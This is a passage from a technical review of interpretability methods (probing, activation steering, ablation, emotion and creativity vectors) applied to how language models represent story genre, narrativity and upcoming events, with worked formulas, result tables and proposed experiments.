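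Methods that describe hidden states in words need a text-only baseline just as much. In these methods, a second language model receives the first one's activations and answers questions about them. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two such methods on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better method averaged 64% and the other 38%. The same model also averaged 64% when it read the original text without the activations. With Ministral 8B, reading the text gave 68%, better than either method. If someone used such a method to ask which genre a user had requested, the answer might come entirely from story details such as airlocks.

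### Predicting the next event in a story

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim et al., 2026), a large study, compares hidden states recorded while a model writes a story with the text written so far. It tests whether the states contain information about events that the model has not yet written. Four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters (OLMo 3.1, Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Mistral Small 3.2) each wrote 500 stories from the same prompt, "Write a long story".

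Another language model, GPT-6 Sol, then picked out 23,355 main events from the 2,000 stories, about 12 per story. It labelled each event by the kind of change it involves: internal (within a character), social (between characters) or world-state (in the story's outer world). An event can have more than one label. The keeper's decision to leave the lighthouse would be internal, his quarrel with his brother social, and the failure of the lamp world-state. Three people checked a sample of 30 stories by OLMo, and at least two of the three accepted the event in 92% of cases.

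At the end of each event, linear probes used the hidden state to predict the labels of the next event, the one after that, and so on. Each story's events were either all in the training set or all in the test set. The metric was average precision, which is high when the probe ranks events with the label above those without it. A predictor that gave every event the same score would have an average precision equal to the label's overall frequency.

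| Model | Score for the next event | Gain over label frequency | Gain over the better main text predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.701 | 0.229 | 0.090 |
| Qwen | 0.643 | 0.213 | 0.041 |
| Gemma | 0.754 | 0.282 | 0.081 |
| Mistral | 0.656 | 0.190 | 0.081 |

The probes beat label frequency for at least the next four events in every model, and for the next nine in Gemma. Their advantage generally shrank for events further ahead. The evidence for the most distant events is limited because few stories have that many events left.

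The two main text predictors used a separate model's embeddings of the story so far. One embedded the whole text, and the other averaged the embeddings of its parts. The probes significantly outperformed both only when predicting the next event. From the second event onwards, there was no reliable evidence that the hidden states predicted better than the text. Much of the apparent lookahead could therefore come from what the story has already established. For example, a long quarrel makes a reconciliation likely, and a reader can predict that from the text alone.

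Even the hidden states' advantage in predicting the next event may be smaller than it looks. For OLMo, Qwen and Mistral, an embedding of just the last three sentences predicted the next event better than either of the main text predictors, though not as well as the hidden states. The embedding also comes from a different network than the one writing the story. The story-writing model uses its hidden state at the end of an event to choose its next words, so that state would naturally contain the next event in an accessible form.

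Because the prompt never changed, the text so far determined the hidden state, just as in re-reading. The states therefore could not contain any information about the next event that was absent from the text. The gains of 0.041 to 0.090 are in usable information, and Jung and colleagues accept that stronger text predictors might reduce them. The study also can't measure $I(G;H \mid X)$ for genre, because all 2,000 stories answered the same request and $G$ never varied.

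The method would work well with prompts that name different genres. Romances presumably contain more social events than science fiction does, so the instruction would help to predict what comes next. The hidden states would have access to the instruction, which the text predictor lacks. Giving it to the text predictor too would show how much of the probe's advantage came from the instruction.

Jung and colleagues also tested whether a direction found by a probe can change a story. They took the direction that predicts that the next event will be social, and either added it to or subtracted it from the hidden state at every step of writing. In OLMo, with 100 stories per condition, adding it at a high strength raised the average share of social events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. At double that strength, the changes were 26 and 33 points. But the shares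 of the other two kinds of event also changed, and at the higher strength, seven of the 100 stories with the direction added contained no identifiable events.

The same procedure failed in Gemma, even though its probes were the most accurate of the four. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, weak steering had no clear effect. Stronger steering in either direction reduced social events and made most of the stories incoherent. At the two highest strengths, none of the steered outputs contained any events. The choice of layer or the method used to set the strength may have caused the failure, rather than Gemma itself, but comparing two models isn't enough to tell which.

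## Does the model use the genre information a probe finds?

A probe can find genre information that has no effect on what the model writes. In the earlier example with a vocabulary of three words, the third entry of the hidden state affected no word's score. If that entry were 5 under every science fiction instruction and −5 under every romance instruction, a probe could still use it to identify the requested genre perfectly. It takes steering or ablation to find out that the model doesn't use this information.

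### Information that a task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed how easily a network can carry information that doesn't help with its task. They trained sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into a vector, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Some encoders saw only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and couldn't help with the task. Yet a probe on one of these encoders could tell past from present in new sentences 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for an encoder of the same design trained on equally many ordinary pairs. Guessing would score 50%.

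Much of the tense information came from the encoders' starting word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. With random starting vectors, the same design scored 61.4% on tense instead of 82.5%. Training does little to remove information that enters a network with the words and does no harm. The word "airlock" could bring in genre information in the same way. A probe would then classify the hidden state there as science fiction, even if the model used the word only to predict that someone is about to open a hatch.

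These encoders were older, non-transformer networks with a narrow task. A language model has to predict every kind of text, so it probably uses most of what it encodes. But it can use a piece of information in one layer and not in another.

### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing a property and measuring the damage. They studied BERT, which predicts a word from the words on both sides of it. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe beat guessing the most common label. If $w$ is a direction of length 1, removing it means computing

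$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

With $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (1, 0.5)$, $w \cdot h$ is 1, so $h'$ is $(0.4, -0.3)$. The new state has no component along $w$, because $w \cdot h'$ is 0.

Any large change to the states might harm predictions, so they also removed equal numbers of random directions. BERT's accuracy at predicting words was about 94% before any removal:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
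|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT evidently needed the part of speech but not phrase boundaries at this point, although a probe could find the boundaries far more often than the 59% expected from guessing. Across the study's six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from removing a property, though six are too few to establish much.

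The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the set-up. In these runs, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues masked that word, removing phrase-boundary information did slightly more harm than removing random directions. They also removed the information just before the final prediction, so earlier layers could already have used it.

Removing the requested genre is harder while a model is writing a story, because a later layer can retrieve it from the instruction. A researcher could remove the genre direction at every layer and token, including the tokens of the instruction. But the more of the context this covers, the more it resembles deleting the instruction, which would obviously change the story.

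### A causal test for genre

A test for genre could combine addition and removal. The researcher first computes the difference between the average hidden states under the two instructions, at the same layer $\ell$ and over the same text:

$$v_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{science fiction}} - \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{romance}}$$

Comparing activations on the same text keeps story content, such as airlocks and spaceships, from affecting the difference. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) treats the choice of where to read the activations as a variable to test.

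In the first half of the test, the model receives a neutral instruction, "Write a story about a lighthouse keeper", and the researcher adds $c\,v_\ell$ to the hidden state at every token it writes. If the neutral average lies midway between the other two, $c = 0.5$ moves it to the science fiction average and $c = -0.5$ moves it to the romance average. In the second half, the model receives the science fiction instruction, and the researcher resets the component along $v_\ell$ to its neutral average $m$:

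$$h' = h - (\hat v_\ell \cdot h - m)\,\hat v_\ell$$

where $\hat v_\ell$ is $v_\ell$ rescaled to length 1. Readers who don't know which stories came from which condition then judge the genre and the coherence of each story. The researcher repeats both halves with random directions and makes changes of the same size. The interesting outcomes are those in which the genre direction has a clearly larger effect than the random ones:

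| Adding the direction produces science fiction | Resetting it weakens science fiction | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The direction affects genre, and the model may normally rely on it |
| Yes | No | The direction can control genre, but the model has another way to follow the instruction |
| No | Yes | The model relies on the direction, but it isn't enough to produce the genre |
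| No | No | The information is idle there, or the layer, strength or direction was wrong |

Random directions are a fairly weak control. In a model whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 1/64, so adding a random direction barely changes the hidden state along any direction the model uses. A stronger control would use a real but irrelevant contrast, such as the difference between instructions for a story set in a city and one set in the countryside. If that direction also turned neutral stories into science fiction, the effect wouldn't be specific to genre.

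The researcher should choose the steering layer and strength on prompts separate from the test prompts, as with a probe's layer, because trying 20 layers at ten strengths gives 200 chances for a weak direction to look effective.

Nobody seems to have published this full test for science fiction and romance.

### When steering takes a different route

Even a clear success in the first half wouldn't prove that the model normally uses the direction. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared steering a model with letting it do the same task unaided. In one setting, Llama saw ten English words with their Spanish translations, then a new word to translate. A second version of the prompt shuffled the translations, so that "dog" might go with "gato". The researchers built a steering vector from correctly paired prompts and added it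 while Llama processed a shuffled prompt. In the other setting, a Qwen model converted verbs from present to past tense.

Steering worked in both Llama and Qwen. The reference intervention replaced the final token's hidden states at the steered layer and all later layers with those from the correct prompt. Steering had 82% of its effect in Llama and 54% in Qwen. But the steering vector was 26 times as long as the median natural difference between the two prompts' hidden states in Llama, and 77 times as long in Qwen. Scaled down to that natural length, it had almost no effect. Replacing the hidden state at the steered layer alone with the one from the correct prompt had less than 2% of the reference effect.

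Successful steering therefore didn't recreate the state the model reaches on its own. Shih and colleagues chose these two settings because steering worked well there, so they are hardly representative. Still, a genre experiment should report how large its push is. If the average states under the two instructions are one unit apart, and it takes a push of 26 units to make the model write about a spaceship, the push isn't reproducing the instruction's effect. If a one-unit push failed, that would be less informative, because an instruction affects many layers and tokens at once, and a change to one layer may be too small a part of that.

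Steering also varied in specificity. Llama responded selectively to the vector for its task, but Qwen also responded to several other structured directions of the same size. The city and countryside comparison is meant to detect this problem.

In another experiment in the same paper, the model clearly does compute with the altered value. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves in an abstract puzzle and write down the state after each one. They then changed the model's internal representation of a written state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases in one puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% when they changed random directions instead. When they kept the altered state but changed the next move, the result changed to match.

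For genre, the equivalent would be an effect that fits the story so far. Adding the direction should make "airlock" more likely after "The keeper opened the", and "moons" more likely after "Above the sea hung two". In the toy model with two word lists, raising $s$ promotes the same few words after every opening, so the model would fail this check even though it responds strongly to steering. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that steering finds something that controls the output, but showing that it is a variable in the model's own computation takes more evidence.

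Failure to steer is ambiguous too. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested five groups of factual concepts at a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. A small neural network could read the concepts at that layer, with scores above 0.7, but steering had no effect because the direction that separated them didn't line up with the model's output.

A difference of averages also works poorly if the direction of the shift varies between examples. Suppose changing romance to science fiction shifts the hidden state by (1, 0) in a lighthouse story and by (0, 1) in a story about a baker. The average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine of only 0.71 with either shift. If the baker's shift were (−1, 0), the average would be zero and there would be nothing to add, even though genre affects both states. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that how closely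 the shifts align predicts whether steering succeeds. Researchers can calculate this alignment before steering, which makes a later failure easier to interpret.

### Removing what makes a text a story

The largest removal experiment on stories concerns narrativity, which is how story-like a text is, rather than its genre. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* defines narrativity as the average of three ratings from 1 to 5: agency, the sequencing of events, and the building of a world that a reader can imagine. Science fiction and romance would both score highly on this scale.

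The researchers ran 13,530 short texts, from fairy tales to legal contracts, through GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Other language models had rated each text for narrativity. The researchers selected every component whose average activity had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with these ratings. In Llama, this gave 28 attention heads, 4,157 neurons and 1,211 sparse autoencoder features. They then ablated each set and measured how much worse the models predicted 394 other texts, which humans had rated.

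Ablating the features increased loss more on the more narrative texts. The correlation between narrativity and the increase in loss was 0.83 to 0.86 in the three models, compared with 0.07 or less for random feature sets of the same size. Ablating the neurons gave correlations of 0.65 to 0.84. The evidence for attention heads was much weaker, and ablating the two heads selected in GPT-2 had no such effect.

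Part of this result follows from how the researchers chose the components. A feature that is more active on stories contributes more to the hidden states there, so removing it takes more away from stories than from contracts. The random sets are also a weak control. In Gemma, only about 100 of the 16,000 or so features at each layer are active at a typical token, so removing most random features changes nothing there. Many of the selected features respond to something far more common, and automatic descriptions of several mention only punctuation and the ends of sentences. A fairer control would use random features that are active as often as the selected ones.

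The effect on new text is harder to explain away. Ablating the features in Gemma lowered the narrativity of its texts by about 1.5 points on average, compared with 0.4 for random features. In Llama, the drop was about 1.25 points, compared with 0.1. When the prompt asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, the intact Llama wrote about a rider who hits a pothole. After the researchers ablated only the features most closely tied to agency, it wrote that the task requires patience and that the first step is to identify the problem. Ablation also made repetitive or nearly empty output more common (14.1% of Llama's texts, against 7.0% for random features), but excluding those texts hardly changed the result.

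So these features matter to whether the model writes a story at all, but it's less clear what they do. The researchers ablated them in both the prompt and the text that followed, so the ablation may have removed part of the request rather than the model's ability to carry it out. Ablating them only in the newly written text would help distinguish these explanations.

Matching features to the three parts of narrativity had mixed success. Removing the agency features reduced the rating for event sequencing more than removing the event features did, and removing the world-building features had no selective effect. Compared with random ablation, ablating the features also reduced accuracy at choosing the right ending for a story. In English, accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points in Gemma and 6.4 in Llama. In Russian, Chinese and Hindi, it fell clearly in Gemma but not in Llama. Ablation made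 both models slightly better at avoiding common misconceptions, but it made Gemma worse at preferring replies that stuck to the facts it had been given.

The same method could work for story genre, using features that are more active in science fiction than in romance. If the ablation succeeded, the model would still write a coherent story about a lighthouse keeper, but it would no longer be science fiction. If the model explained how lighthouses work instead, the features would represent narrative rather than story genre.

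### Steering fiction

A probe trained on finished science fiction could find a direction that helps the model recognise the genre but not write in it. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues ran a related experiment on creativity in *Steering Large Language Models to Evaluate and Amplify Creativity* (2024). They took 500 creative writing prompts and had GPT-4o write a dull version of each. In one original prompt, a space tanker crashes and spills its cargo, while in the dull version it delivers the cargo without incident. They used the difference between Llama3-8B's average internal states on the two kinds of prompt as a creativity direction.

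They used the direction both to change stories and to score them. They reported that adding it at layer 8 made the model's output more creative. A larger model was about as good as a human annotator at telling which of two texts had been steered. A story's score was the average cosine between its hidden states and the direction. Stories from creative prompts scored higher than stories from dull ones, and adding the direction raised the scores of stories from dull prompts.

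The second of those score increases may be automatic. The researchers added three times a direction of length 1. For a hidden state of length 4 at right angles to that direction, this raises the cosine with the direction from 0 to 0.6, whatever the model writes. The result for creative prompts doesn't have this problem, but Olson and colleagues recorded the states while the model was writing, with the prompt in the context, and included the prompt in the average. The score could therefore reflect the request and not the story. To test whether reading and writing share a direction, they would have to score the same stories as the model re-reads them without the prompts.

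The paper also didn't compare the direction with random ones, and the direction may have captured something other than creativity. The dull prompts often state that nothing happens. In the paper's main example, the unsteered model discussed the premise and asked the user a question, while the steered model told a story, which is closer to a difference in narrativity than in creativity.

In *Activation Steering for Creative Estrangement* (2026), Vechtomova, French and colleagues steered longer passages of up to 400 tokens. They wanted prose that makes ordinary things seem strange, in the manner of the film directors Andrei Tarkovsky and David Lynch. They built their main vector from 60 pairs of plain and estranged passages and added it at layer 13 of Llama 3.1 8B. They gradually reduced the vector's strength to zero by token 200 because a constant strength made the text repetitive.

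Adding the vector at moderate strengths made the prose more literary but hardly any stranger. Raising the strength from 7.5 to 8 increased the estrangement rating from 2.5 to 3.5 out of 5, but lowered coherence from 3.8 to about 2.7. Adding a second vector at the next layer, built from pairs that differed only in whether something impossible happened, gave estrangement ratings of roughly 2.0 to 3.3 with less loss of coherence. Mistral 7B showed a similar pattern.

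The steered stories also differed in style from the prompted ones. When asked for fragmented, experimental prose, the model used ellipses, broken sentences and lower-case letters. Steering produced grammatical sentences that contradicted one another, such as "The bus was late. The bus was early." This fits the idea that steering and instructions produce a style in different ways. But the comparison is uneven, because the prompts asked for fragmentation while the steering vectors came from passages with mostly conventional grammar. A fairer prompt would have asked for impossible events in plain sentences. Six readers judged the steered text stranger in 16 of 24 comparisons. Guessing would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

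*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) used steering to change a story's mood over its course. The steering vector was the difference between a small Llama model's average states on 74 calm passages and 117 stormy ones from *Typhoon*, Joseph Conrad's novella about a steamship. Steering that adapted as the story developed followed a planned arc from calm to storm better than prompting did. However, the same probe selected among candidate continuations and measured how well the result followed the arc, which gave the adaptive method an advantage.

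A sea story can include both a calm scene and a storm, so this direction covers only part of what distinguishes genres. If a science fiction direction mostly added danger and machinery, it might make the lighthouse story more like a thriller.

### Emotion vectors from stories written to order

Work on emotion offers a closer precedent for building a genre direction. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who feel a given emotion. It wrote 12 stories for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, or 205,200 in total. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over each story from the fiftieth token onwards, averaged the results across stories, and subtracted the mean across emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally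 neutral text.

According to Anthropic, the researchers got these activations by feeding the finished stories back through the model. If they left out the writing instruction, the model was only re-reading the stories. The vectors responded to the right emotions in documents the model had not written, and they also affected its behaviour. The researchers had the model choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a vector closely matched the correlation between the vector's natural activity and the model's preferences ($r$ = 0.85).

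This is stronger evidence of use than a single successful steering experiment, because the vectors' activity without steering predicted which way and how far steering with each one would change the model's choices. However, the evidence concerns preferences, not genre, and the steering strength was half the typical size of the hidden state, which may be well above the differences that occur naturally.

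In *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,875 stories for 23 emotions, and a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, read them. Claude could not use the name of the emotion or a direct synonym, which makes it harder for a vector to capture only the label. A genre version of this experiment could ban "science fiction", "romance" and their obvious synonyms, then test whether a vector found while a model reads the stories changes what that model writes.

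The outcome to measure is the story itself. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports effects in the expected direction in all nine models tested, but its main table gives them as changes in activation, from about 17 units in one model to 7,591 in another. The differences between models mostly reflect the geometry of their hidden states, and the change in activation doesn't show how much the text changed.

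Emotion also differs from genre in how long it lasts. A lighthouse keeper may be lonely in one sentence and delighted in the next, while the story remains a romance. The vectors found by Sofroniew and colleagues follow whichever emotion matters at the current token. They don't keep a continuous record of how a character feels, though the model can recover this by attending to earlier tokens. If the model handles genre in the same way, its genre direction might be active at the first kiss and inactive while the keeper trims the lamp. A researcher who removed the direction only during the lamp scene would then find no effect.
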